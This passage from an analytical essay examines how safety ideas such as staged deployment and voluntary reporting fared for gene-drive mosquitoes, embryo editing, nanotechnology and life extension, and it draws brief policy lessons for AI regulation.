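The main technical reply is to make mosquitoes whose modification disappears by itself. At the extreme, the modified males are sterile, so they mate but leave no offspring. Other modified mosquitoes are fertile but lack a gene drive, so they pass on the modification at the ordinary rate. If carriers leave 20% fewer offspring than other mosquitoes, a rare gene falls to about 11% of its starting level in ten generations ($0.8^{10}$). Researchers have also proposed drives that stop working after a certain time or outside a certain area.

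Some of these designs are already in use outdoors. Healio's *Q&A* (2021) notes that the company Oxitec began releasing self-limiting males in the Florida Keys in April 2021 to reduce the local population of a mosquito that spreads dengue. An operator can end such a programme by stopping the releases, but has to continue them to maintain the benefit.

James and colleagues found no modelling to suggest that the self-limiting designs of the time could appreciably reduce malaria across sub-Saharan Africa. They thought a self-limiting version could still be a useful rehearsal, providing some environmental data, giving regulators experience, and letting staff practise containment before they handled a real drive. But because its spread was deliberately limited, it would never interact with the environment in quite the same way, and testing it could delay the real product. Removing the ability to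 spread makes a trial reversible but prevents people from studying that spread, which is what they most need to learn about.

### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

Target Malaria, a research consortium with funding from the Gates Foundation, followed this cautious route. It planned to test sterile males, then fertile males that have mostly sons, and perhaps eventually a gene drive. Its partner in Burkina Faso, the Research Institute in Health Sciences, joined in 2012 and began discussions that year in Bana, the village where the first release took place.

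Target Malaria's *Results of the small-scale release* (2022) gives the timeline of one small step. The institute imported eggs in 2016 and applied for permission in November 2017. Village representatives agreed in May 2018, and the national biosafety agency approved the release that August. On July 1, 2019, the team released about 6,400 sterile modified males and, for comparison, about 8,400 unmodified ones. It was the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa.

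Yao, the field coordinator, reports in *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* that the team recaptured 527 of the insects over 20 days. The modified males joined mating swarms, but they died sooner and travelled less than the unmodified ones. The team found no modified mosquitoes in monthly collections over seven months, which was reassuring but unsurprising, since sterile males have no descendants. The trial taught the team a lot about rearing, marking and tracking mosquitoes in a village, but almost nothing about how a gene would spread.

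The second release came six years later. In July 2025 the biosafety agency and the environmental assessment agency approved it, according to Target Malaria (2025). A national ethics committee had also approved it, and the communities at the field sites had agreed. On August 11 the researchers released about 16,000 male mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan. These carried a modification that gives them almost exclusively male offspring. They had no gene drive, so the modification would have died out over a limited number of generations.

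On August 18 the authorities told the Target Malaria team to stop. *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025) describes judicial police sealing offices and laboratories and searching everyone in case they had mosquitoes in their pockets. On August 22 the research ministry announced that it had ended all of the project's activities in Burkina Faso. Scientists killed the mosquitoes in their insectary, and the government sent a team to spray the village with insecticide. The research ministry also supervises the biosafety agency that had approved the release six weeks earlier.

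Target Malaria maintains that the release went ahead as its permits required, and nobody has published evidence that it did any harm. The project therefore failed at its second step for reasons unrelated to anything the step revealed about the mosquitoes. The government was able to stop the work, and stopping it could still be effective because these mosquitoes had no gene drive. If the males had carried an effective drive, they would have had a week to mate before the police arrived, and the spraying might not have caught them all.

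A defender of the government could reasonably reply that agreement from a few villages and some agencies isn't agreement from a country, especially when the project's eventual product might cross borders. But the government's own agencies had given the approval, and if a ministry can discard it within weeks, researchers have little reason to treat the next country's approval as settled.

#### Effects elsewhere

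The shutdown also hurt the consortium's work in Uganda. *Mosquito gene drive cancellation disrupts Africa's malaria research* (Nakkazi, 2025) reports that the shutdown threatened to upset timelines, raise costs and force changes to field studies, and that Ugandan scientists lost the chance to build on data from Burkina Faso. Staged release is meant to let researchers apply what they learn at one site to the next, so losing one site can set back the whole sequence.

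In September 2025 Uganda's gene drive work was still confined to laboratories, according to The Independent, a Ugandan publication. Think Global Health reports that the consortium is still working there with strains that lack a drive, but has no plans to release any. No gene drive mosquito has been released in Africa, but research continues. In Tanzania, scientists have developed mosquitoes that block malaria parasites and could be given a drive, and have tested them in containment. Equatorial Guinea has partnered with a University of California programme and is considering gene drives for its malaria strategy. LSHTM's *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*, dated October 15, 2026, announces a three-year project on modified mosquitoes aimed at an invasive species.

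### Heritable embryo editing

With edited embryos, the first stage outside the laboratory is the birth of a child. If an edit goes wrong, doctors can't undo it, so the child lives with it for life and may pass it on. The danger to the wider population is much smaller than with a gene drive, because an edited gene spreads only by ordinary inheritance.

*Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a 2020 report from a commission convened by the American academies of medicine and science and Britain's Royal Society, sets out the most detailed staged plan. The commission wanted no pregnancies from edited embryos until researchers could reliably make precise changes without also making unwanted ones. The first uses would be for serious diseases caused by a single gene, and would change the harmful version of the gene to a common healthy one. Couples would qualify only if they had little or no chance of having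 a genetically related child without the disease. Regulators would follow the children's health over the long term before allowing wider use.

The plan is careful, but doctors could learn only a limited amount from its early stages. Laboratories usually test a few cells from an embryo, so they can miss a wrong edit in the others. Some harms might take decades to appear, and very few couples would qualify at first. Even if editing seriously harmed one child in three, there would be about a 30% chance that three edited children would all grow up healthy ($(2/3)^3 \approx 0.30$).

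#### He Jiankui

In November 2018, it emerged that a team led by He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. A third edited child was born the following year. The commission's detailed pathway came later, partly in response, but the US National Academies had already published strict conditions in 2017. These included that the edit target a serious disease, that there be no reasonable alternative, and that the edit change the gene to a version already common in people.

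The experiment met none of these. The fathers had HIV, and the team tried to disable a gene called CCR5, which helps the virus enter cells. Fertility clinics could already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm. The edits didn't reproduce the natural mutation known to protect people, and one twin had only one altered copy of the gene, which would give her little protection. The team said it knew this before transferring the embryo. In December 2019 a Chinese court found that He and two colleagues had forged ethical review documents and practised medicine illegally, and sentenced He to three years in prison.

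A staged process would have caught the technical failure, since the team's own test had. The process failed because one group could work outside it. The work needed only an editing tool that thousands of laboratories had, some skilled embryologists and a willing clinic. Several American scientists had learned of the plan beforehand, and none warned the public. They had no obvious international body to tell, so the 2020 commission proposed a way for people to report such concerns.

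### Different failures need different remedies

More testing is the right response when a modification doesn't behave as expected. It worked on a small scale in Bana, where researchers found that their modified males were weaker than unmodified ones and could plan the next release accordingly. More testing would not have saved the project in 2025, because the government's decision did not depend on better data.

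Think Global Health suggests changes that address consent more directly. Public bodies would own the trials, independent African-led groups would run them, and everyone would know in advance how a trial would be stopped. Developers would supply the mosquitoes and the safety data but would not be the chief advocates and judges of their own product. This might make approval harder to dismiss as the work of outsiders, but it's no guarantee, since a national institute was already leading the work in Burkina Faso. For a real gene drive, neighbouring countries would also have to agree before the first release, because a refusal afterwards might come too late.

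Neither better data nor better consultation would have stopped He. Stopping someone who intends to deceive an ethics committee depends on law enforcement, clinic licensing and colleagues willing to speak up. Laws against embryo editing were already common. In a 2020 survey, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly permitted it. China has since made the practice a specific crime. The prison sentence may have deterred others, but nobody can know how many people were considering it.

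In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members mostly work on treatments that patients don't pass on to their children, so they have an interest in avoiding another scandal, as well as good scientific reasons for caution. A moratorium would give researchers time to improve the methods in the laboratory. Better methods would also make heritable editing easier for anyone willing to ignore the moratorium, which is the same problem as with mirror life.

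By late 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were pursuing embryo editing. Preventive had raised about $30 million and said it would first investigate whether the technique could be made safe. A staged process should begin this way, and it would be unfair to treat the company as another He Jiankui. But since 2015 Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so a company can't seek permission for the next step at home. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had been looking at places where the work might be allowed, including the United Arab Emirates. If one country agrees, its regulator could decide on the first stage for everyone else.

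## What happened to the safety plans for nanotechnology?

Most of the safety plans for molecular manufacturing have not been needed, because nobody has built the self-copying machines they were meant for. Nanomaterials did arrive, but toxicologists and product regulators did far more to make them safe than the planners did. The planners did find a safer way to design self-copying machines, but they also frightened people so much that many scientists avoided the subject.

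### Rules for machines that didn't exist

In February 1999, twelve people, including Drexler, met in Monterey, California, to draft safety rules for molecular manufacturing. They used the NIH's recombinant DNA rules as a model because companies had followed those voluntarily. The Foresight Institute, which co-sponsored the workshop, published a revised version online in 2000.

The most important of these Foresight Guidelines is that no artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural, uncontrolled environment. A designer could make a replicator depend on a "vitamin" that doesn't exist in nature or on instructions broadcast from outside, or could program it to stop working on a certain date. The replicator would also encrypt its blueprint, so that any copying error would scramble all of it. Bacteria often survive small copying errors, which is how they evolve resistance to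 drugs, but a replicator with a scrambled blueprint couldn't build anything.

In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), the rules about people are weaker than the rules about machines. Anyone could have safe products, but only "responsible actors" who had agreed to the Guidelines would get the technology for developing new ones. Jacobstein acknowledged that people would find it hard to agree on who was responsible. Bostrom's version of differential development has the same problem.

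The workshop's participants wanted funders of nanotechnology research to adopt the rules. By 2006 Jacobstein had turned them into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments could rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. He admitted that explicit discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". His history of the project mentions talks, reviews and congressional testimony, but no funder that had adopted the rules. NIH had succeeded in 1976 partly because scientists were eager to do experiments and needed its money, whereas Foresight had no such grants to withhold and no researchers were waiting for permission to build a replicator.

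### How fast could replicators spread?

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, estimated how quickly self-copying machines could consume the living world, a scenario usually called "grey goo". Suppose each machine makes its own weight in new machines every $\tau$ seconds, and every new part starts work at once. Growing from a mass of $M_0$ to a mass of $M$ then takes

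$$t = \tau \ln(M/M_0)$$

Freitas thought the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and weigh $1.7 \times 10^{-18}$ kg. The carbon in all living things would be enough for about $1.2 \times 10^{15}$ kg of them. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the total mass to the mass of one replicator is about 76, so if copying takes 100 seconds, the descendants of a single machine could consume the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

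Physical limits would slow the replicators down. Drifting on the wind from one place, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, though an attacker who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours. Distance is therefore much better protection against an accident than against an attack. Heat would be a limit in both cases, because fast replicators would give off enough for monitors to notice. Freitas calculated that replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global warming, which he took as roughly the threshold for immediate detection, would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Slower ones might escape thermal monitoring, but they would take many years, and people could find them by sampling.

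Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined seemed to allow early detection, but detection helps only if a defence is ready. In his scenario of airborne machines that run on sunlight and carbon dioxide, the machines go from blocking 1% of the sunlight to blocking all of it in about three and a half hours. Better dust monitors might detect them sooner. Defensive nanorobots would remove them by sweeping a very fine net through the whole atmosphere, which would take about a day per sweep. This would require keeping 88 kg of the robots at each of a million launch sites. Like Drexler's active shields, this defence depends on the defenders having already mastered molecular manufacturing.

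Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on non-biological machines that forage and copy themselves, with an exemption for computer simulations. He also wanted satellites to watch for unexplained hot spots, and a long-term research programme on countermeasures. The moratorium would have hardly affected researchers, because nobody could build such a machine. Governments never adopted it, and its absence has made no difference so far.

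### Bill Joy's call to stop

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wanted a much broader halt. In an essay published by Wired (2000) in the same month as Freitas's paper, he grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He feared that knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with them. He proposed "relinquishment", giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

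Joy rejected Drexler's active shield because it might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect, much as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. This worry was reasonable, because Freitas's atmospheric net would take more than $10^{22}$ nanorobots, and a flaw in their design could itself be a catastrophe.

Others replied that giving up the research would be worse. In *Promise and Peril*, published that October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) argued that the technologies were inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the stronger claim that a ban would increase the danger, because it would mainly slow responsible groups working on defences. But if careless laboratories obeyed the ban as well as careful ones, it could reduce the risk of an accident, even if a determined attacker ignored it.

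The two sides drew opposite lessons from the ban on biological weapons. Joy's best example of relinquishment was the American decision to give up these weapons, which the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention later extended to other countries. Jacobstein used the treaty as a warning, because a signatory was violating it on a massive scale almost from the start. Both are right about the history, since the United States did give up its weapons and the Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly expanded its programme.

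Joy's essay didn't stop any research on molecular manufacturing, but it brought fears about replicators to a much larger audience just as the US government was starting to spend heavily on nanotechnology. Joy also joined a Foresight discussion in May 2000 and suggested that developers should have to carry insurance, an idea that Jacobstein worked into the Guidelines.

### Could anyone build an assembler?

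Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was a leading advocate of that spending. He thought that talk of replicators threatened public support for nanotechnology, and that replicators were impossible. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit, since they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

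In *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, Baum (2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler replied to Smalley that he had never proposed machines with fingers that handle individual atoms. His machines would bring reactive molecules together in the right position, and the atoms within each molecule would stay bonded to their neighbours, as in ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, already assemble molecules without fingers.

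Smalley responded to the comparison with enzymes by writing that the enzymes we know work in water and can't make a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. He argued that if Drexler's machines worked in water, they could build little beyond the materials of biology, and if they didn't, they would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered. Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices could do the job of water in a dry factory, and would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in the right place. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short".

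Smalley's "fingers" objection was weak because it applied to a machine Drexler hadn't proposed. His question about the list of reactions was much better. If mechanical positioning works for hundreds of useful reactions, Drexler's factory is at least plausible, but if it works for only five, the factory could make very little. The four letters couldn't settle this question because it requires experiments and detailed calculations.

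The letters ended badly, with Smalley telling Drexler that he and the people around him had "scared our children". Smalley had read school essays in which many students worried about self-copying nanobots. Drexler accused Smalley of trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility. A scientist can have an interest in saying a machine won't work, and someone who has spent 20 years promoting it can have an interest in saying it will, but either could still be right.

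### From roaming machines to factories

By then Drexler had a better answer to the fear of grey goo. In a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, he and Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-copying machines. A desktop factory could hold many specialised devices, each fixed in place and doing one small job. Jacobstein compares a device removed from such a factory to a light bulb pulled from its socket, since the device would have no fuel, no instructions and no way of making another.

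This design would be simpler and more efficient, so a manufacturer would have no commercial reason to do the difficult work of building a free-living replicator. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, called the scenario "an obsolete distraction", although he maintained that it was physically possible. Somebody could still build a replicator on purpose.

Exponential growth is still possible, however. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler estimated that a metre-sized factory could make the parts for another one in about 1,000 seconds, given enough power and cooling. Even if people took a day to build and set up each copy, one factory could become more than a thousand in ten days ($2^{10} = 1{,}024$). The factories would stay where people put them, but they could make weapons. Drexler therefore thought the main danger was what people would choose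 to do with the technology, which is a problem for dual-use evaluation more than for containment.

#### The taboo

Drexler warned about replicators in 1986 because he feared that people would be too excited by the benefits to consider the risks. In his account, the warning drew too much attention to the risks. The word "nanotechnology" spread to many unrelated kinds of research, and scientists in those fields tried to distance themselves from grey goo by denying that molecular manufacturing was possible. He says this led to the decade-long American taboo on the subject. In 2004 he wrote that, given another chance, he would still discuss the dangers, but would choose a less catchy name than "grey goo" and describe factories sooner.

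Some evidence supports this account. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that politicians in Washington thought they were investing in Drexler's vision, while an industry representative dismissed it as fantasy. An early version of the US nanotechnology bill called for a study of molecular manufacturing, but the law Congress passed in 2003 called for a study of "molecular self-assembly" instead.

Whether the taboo held back the technology by much is less clear. Richard Jones, a physicist who has studied Drexler's proposals, told Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, that progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard. Other countries also had large nanotechnology programmes, and none has built a nanofactory. The American arguments may have discouraged researchers elsewhere, but the potential military and economic advantages were so large that at least one government should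 have been tempted to ignore those arguments.

#### Where the technology stands

Open Philanthropy investigated the technology around 2015 under the name "atomically precise manufacturing" and interviewed five specialists. It found no scientific consensus on whether the full version was possible. An earlier review by the US National Academies had identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of products of the factory he proposed. The review recommended funding experiments.

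In 2015 no one had a research programme focused on the whole goal. The US government's nanotechnology initiative had a budget of more than $1.5 billion, about 1,800 times the Foresight Institute's 2013 revenue, but spent it on other things. No one had a technical research agenda for making the technology safe, either. Open Philanthropy listed as an unanswered question whether anyone could speed up some defensive technology to offset the danger, although Drexler had proposed active shields almost 30 years earlier.

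By late 2026, nobody had built a nanofactory. Foresight Institute's *From Feynman to Nanofactories* describes one as a proposal that would begin with simulations and require extensive engineering. Researchers can move single atoms with a microscope tip and fold DNA into complicated shapes, and AI tools have made proteins much easier to design. Drexler favours a route that starts with such biological molecules and gradually moves to harder materials, but designing a protein that floats in water is still far from building a factory that makes solid objects to order.

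Forecasts made around 2000 expected molecular assemblers too soon. Joy thought the crucial breakthrough was quite likely within 20 years. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, expected molecular assembly to be helping fight poverty and disease by the 2020s, a decade with about three years left. Drexler was more accurate in 2015, when he said he didn't expect nanofactories within ten years, though a well-organised project might build them in that time.

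#### What planning early achieved

The best result of planning so far ahead was a change of design that removes the reason to build free-living replicators. It came before anyone had money or a reputation tied up in building them, and it took only a few people and some calculations. The change could turn out to be very valuable if nanofactories are ever built.

The detailed plans became outdated. Many of the Foresight rules of 2000 concern replicators that designers had stopped wanting by 2004. Drexler's shields were meant to counter a threat he later considered much less urgent than ordinary weapons made in very large quantities. People who plan 30 years ahead have to guess what a technology will look like as well as what it will do, and a vivid guess that turns out to be wrong can be hard to retract.

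The main harm from the safety planning came from publicity, and the planners could have avoided some of it. Only a few experts had to read Freitas's calculations, and only researchers and funders had to know about the Guidelines. But the idea of grey goo reached novelists, newspapers and schoolchildren, who could do nothing about it. With no publicity at all, though, a small group of enthusiasts would have decided which risks mattered, as critics complained had happened at Asilomar.

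### Nanomaterials and the call for a moratorium

The public alarm soon spread to products already on sale. Hughes (2007) recounts in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that Joy's essay introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had discussed for decades. One of them, the ETC Group, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology research until the safety issues were resolved. This would have halted even research on sunscreen, partly because of worries about self-copying robots.

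In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report on nanotechnology at the government's request. They gave molecular manufacturing only a few pages and saw no evidence that it was possible. Open Philanthropy points out that those pages cite few sources and seem to be about Drexler's earlier ideas rather than his proposed factories. The academies covered nanomaterials much more thoroughly. They saw no case for a moratorium if the government adopted suitable rules and paid for research. They recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, even when the same substance was already on sale in larger pieces. They also recommended that independent scientists check nanoparticles before companies used them in consumer products, and that people avoid releasing them into the environment until more was known.

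Treating nanomaterials as new chemicals matters because size can change how a substance behaves. Cutting a cube into cubes one-thousandth as wide increases its total surface area a thousandfold, and chemical reactions happen at surfaces. Very small particles may also reach parts of the lungs or body that larger ones don't. Regulators therefore learn little about carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibres, from a safety test on ordinary carbon.

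People with very different views of nanotechnology could agree to investigate the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* describes these effects as the only issue on which a broad consensus seemed to be forming. Environmentalists worried about damage to nature, and companies worried that unfounded fears would ruin their market, as they believed had happened with genetically modified crops in Europe.

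#### Few companies volunteered

Regulators first needed to know which nanomaterials were in production, and they began by asking companies to tell them. Britain's environment department ran a voluntary reporting scheme from 2006 to 2008 and received about a dozen submissions, not all of them from companies.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a similar programme in January 2008. By the time of its interim report a year later, 29 companies and trade associations had sent information on 123 materials. Only four companies had agreed to develop new safety data, which was the more demanding part of the programme. The agency estimated that the submissions left out about 90% of the different nanomaterials likely to be on the market, and concluded that most companies weren't inclined to test their materials voluntarily.

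DNA suppliers had done better with voluntary screening, probably because a few large companies dominated the business and all faced the same obvious danger. A nanomaterials company had less to gain from reporting, and it risked revealing a trade secret or attracting a regulator's attention while its competitors could stay silent without penalty. The companies with the most worrying products also had the most reason not to take part, so the reports regulators did receive were a poor guide to the products that went unreported.

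#### Binding rules

Compulsory reporting produced much more information. In 2013 France began to require annual declarations from companies that make, import or distribute nanomaterials, and received more than 3,000 in the first year. This isn't directly comparable with the British figure, because one company can file many declarations and the French scheme includes distributors, but the difference is too large for these factors to explain all of it.

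The European Union mostly extended laws it already had. Since 2013 cosmetics companies have had to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists and notify the authorities before selling many products that contain them. Since 2020 the EU's general chemicals law has explicitly required companies to provide safety information on the nanoscale forms of the substances they register. In the United States, the EPA used its existing powers to restrict some new nanomaterials, and in 2017 it introduced a one-time reporting requirement. Jacobstein had predicted in 2006 that regulators would extend existing health and environmental rules to nanomaterials.

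These rules came late. Companies were already selling nanomaterials when the academies reported in 2004, but the EU's chemicals law did not require specific data on them until 2020. Nothing disastrous seems to have happened in the meantime, but some harms that toxicologists worry about, such as cancer from inhaled fibres, can take decades to appear.

#### What toxicologists found

The comparison with asbestos was useful because researchers could test it. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues put carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that caused by long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones didn't. Manufacturers could learn from the experiment which shapes to worry about, but it couldn't show how many fibres a worker would breathe in or whether those fibres would reach the same tissue.

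In 2013 the US agency for workplace safety research recommended a limit of one microgram of carbon nanotubes and nanofibres per cubic metre of air. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly causing cancer in humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others. Specialists were now assessing particular materials, doses and routes of exposure rather than asking whether nanomaterials in general were safe.

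Food regulators worked the same way. Titanium dioxide is a white colouring that contains some nanoparticles. In 2022 the EU banned it as a food additive after its food safety agency said it could no longer rule out damage to DNA. The ban didn't depend on any view of nanotechnology as a whole. By then, companies had used the additive for decades, so most Europeans had already eaten a lot of it.

### Failed plans and untested ones

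| Concept | Molecular manufacturing | Nanomaterials |
|---|---|---|
| Differential development | Safer design found early; defences untested | Safety research helped, but often came after sales began |
| Overhang | Untested: many designs, no factory | Little used: no pause and no obvious jump |
| Dual-use evaluation | Untested: nothing to restrict | Little used: the main worry was toxicity, not misuse |
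| Staged deployment | Untested: no first stage | Mostly failed at first; later rules added checks before sale |

A concept fails when people try it under suitable conditions and it doesn't do what they hoped. Voluntary reporting of nanomaterials failed. So did Foresight's attempt to get funders to adopt its rules, since funders could have signed up without waiting for an assembler. But nobody can say whether artificial vitamins and encrypted blueprints would contain a replicator, so it would be wrong to count them as successes or failures.

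Staged deployment shows the difference. Drexler suggested in 2015 that the first nanofactories should make only a narrow range of products, which their owners could carefully widen over time. He thought that ensuring people built only safe factories was mainly a problem for institutions, and admitted that existing policy had no effective way to stop someone from developing an unrestricted one. The plan hasn't failed, but it has a gap that people could work on before any factory exists. With nanomaterials, companies had real products they could have tested in stages from the beginning, but regulators mostly didn't require them to.

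Overhang is the hardest to judge. Drexler published detailed designs in 1992, and engineers still lack the tools to build them. We would see this if there were a large overhang that had not yet been released, but also if the designs didn't work. Open Philanthropy's interviewees thought that someone watching the field closely was extremely unlikely to be surprised by a sudden dangerous advance, unless it came from a secret government project. This is somewhat reassuring, provided someone is watching the field closely.

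### Lessons for AI

Andrew Maynard, who worked on nanotechnology risks for the US government in the early 2000s, thinks AI developers should learn from this history. In a 2023 article in The Conversation, he and Sean Dudley argued that nanotechnology succeeded because its supporters involved many kinds of people early, including critics and members of the public with no technical training. A 2003 US law committed the government to this approach, and research centres, international bodies and standards committees helped carry it out. Maynard and Dudley complained that American politicians were consulting mainly company executives and technical experts about AI. People outside a field can often see what a technology would do to their jobs or their town, even though they may not understand how it works.

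This is good advice, but there is little evidence that engagement made nanotechnology safe. Maynard helped lead the work he praises. He also co-authored Poland's mouse study, which probably did more to change how companies handle nanotubes than most public meetings did. Most of the companies invited to join the American reporting programme didn't take part. Engagement may still have achieved something more modest by building support for the research and the laws.

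Nanotechnology may also have avoided a public backlash because people stopped noticing it. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* observes that the word has largely dropped out of ordinary conversation. Most nanomaterials are ingredients in other products, such as window coatings, that few people have strong feelings about. *NNI at 20 years*, a retrospective on the US programme, cites an estimate that products depending on nanotechnology brought in about $3 trillion worldwide in 2020. Even if the estimate is right, high sales aren't evidence of safety, and the category is too broad to show much about whether public engagement helped. AI is much harder to ignore because people talk to it and worry that it will take their jobs.

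A Greenpeace campaigner quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017) drew nearly the opposite lesson. He wished people had spent less time worrying about the "ology" and more time working out which specific things were dangerous, and thought they had probably lost ten years as a result. The progress on nanotubes supports his view. But AI may be harder to divide up, because a fault in one general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products.

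The reporting schemes offer a narrower lesson with better evidence behind it. Regulators learned little by asking companies for information and much more by requiring it. Voluntary reporting can be a reasonable start, particularly while officials are still working out what to ask. But the EPA could see within a year that most materials were missing, and it took another eight years to make reporting compulsory. An AI regulator that starts with a voluntary scheme could decide in advance to ask for a law if too few developers take part by a set date.

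## Do the concepts fit life extension?

Staged deployment fits life extension fairly well. The other three concepts mostly don't, because the harms people fear most from longer lives would come from a treatment that works. A dangerous virus does damage when it escapes or somebody misuses it, but an anti-ageing pill could be safe for everyone who takes it and still help a dictator hold power for decades.

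### When success is the problem

The best-known critics of life extension wrote in the early 2000s. Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's council on bioethics, argued that people take life seriously because it is short, and that they would put less into it if they expected to live for centuries. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist on the same council, worried more about society, and argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that societies change their ideas partly because the people who hold the old ones die. If people stayed in their jobs for another 50 years, one generation could keep running governments, companies and universities.

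Han and de Magalhães, in *The ethics case for longevity science*, reply to Kass that if death made life meaningful, short lives would be more meaningful than long ones, which few people believe. But death could make life meaningful without shorter lives being more meaningful, just as a deadline can help a novelist finish a book even though a one-week deadline wouldn't make the book better. The philosopher John K. Davis, who wrote a book on the ethics of life extension, gives a stronger reply in The Conversation, which is that nobody is proposing to make people take the treatment, so anyone who agrees with Kass can refuse it. This doesn't answer Fukuyama, because people who refuse would still live under the long-lived rulers. Davis accepts that a duty not to harm others limits liberty.

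A rough calculation suggests that life extension would add a few years to the average dictatorship and make very long ones more common. Suppose a dictator has a 7% chance each year of losing power to rivals and a 3% chance of dying. The dictator can expect to rule for about ten years. Removing death altogether raises this only to about 14 years, because rivals can still take power. Sandberg studied real dictatorships and also found that life extension would have lengthened them only slightly on average. In the example, however, the chance of ruling for more than 40 years rises from 1.5% to 5.5%.

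Some evidence supports Fukuyama's point about ideas. In 2019 *The Economist* examined eight questions on which American opinion had shifted. On six of them, younger people replacing older ones explained more of the shift than people changing their minds. The economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found that after eminent life scientists died early, researchers who had never worked with them published more in the deceased scientists' fields, and that this work was unusually likely to become highly cited. Neither study shows how much of the resistance to new ideas comes from ageing brains, which a treatment might help, rather than from habit and status, which it wouldn't.

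Han and de Magalhães would rely on term limits and elections to bring in new people. They also point out that Germany and the Nordic countries have stayed innovative as their populations aged. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what would happen if people held professorships for a century, which nobody in those countries has done.

#### Unequal lives

In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, Blake (2025) considers a society in which treatments raise the average lifespan from 80 to 160 years, but mostly for the rich. Citizens of a democracy have to listen to each other and sometimes accept less than they could get. Blake thinks they find this easier when their lives follow roughly the same course. A 50th birthday would mean something different to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 110. Blake cites evidence that very wealthy people already tend to explain poverty in dehumanising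 ways, and fears that a large gap in lifespan would make this worse.

In *Transhumanism and enhanced longevity risks a new age of inequality*, Al-Rodhan (2025) expects a similar division between countries, since some would keep their experienced leaders, soldiers and scientists for much longer. Davis adds that if your neighbours can live to 190, dying at 80 may be a bigger loss than it used to be. Davis suggests measuring the extra loss by multiplying the years the treatment would add by your chance of getting it, so a 20% chance of another 100 years would make your death worse by 20 years.

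None of this persuades Davis that a ban would be right. Transplants aren't banned just because there aren't enough organs for everyone who needs one. Blake doesn't condemn life extension either, and asks only that people keep the danger in mind. The argument is speculative, because no society has had a lifespan gap of 80 years, but smaller gaps exist. Working-class Americans can expect to die at least seven years earlier than wealthy ones, according to a US Senate committee report that Blake cites.

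### Little for a reviewer to flag

A reviewer looking for ways to misuse an anti-ageing pill would find very little, because the worrying use is also the intended one, which is taking the pill to live longer. A few of the tools raise ordinary dual-use questions. For example, a method that helps a gene therapy evade the immune system might interest someone designing a weapon, but it would deserve the same review if the therapy were for haemophilia.

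Drug regulators don't examine the social harms either. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether a drug is safe and effective for the people who take it, not how it would affect pensions or elections. This is probably for the best, because an official who could reject a medicine on the grounds that too many old people would survive would have an alarming power. Han and de Magalhães note that nobody bans cancer treatments for adding to the population. If longer lives did cause overcrowding, Davis would rather limit births than deny people treatment, though he admits this would be politically very difficult.

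### What should come first?

Differential development is hard to apply when the same pill produces the benefit and the harm. A funder can't speed up life extension for nurses while slowing it down for dictators, but can still choose what to pursue first. The most obvious choice is to put healthy years before total years. In Greek myth, Tithonus received eternal life without eternal youth and became ever more frail. Han and de Magalhães say that researchers on ageing want the reverse, a longer healthy life with less illness at the end.

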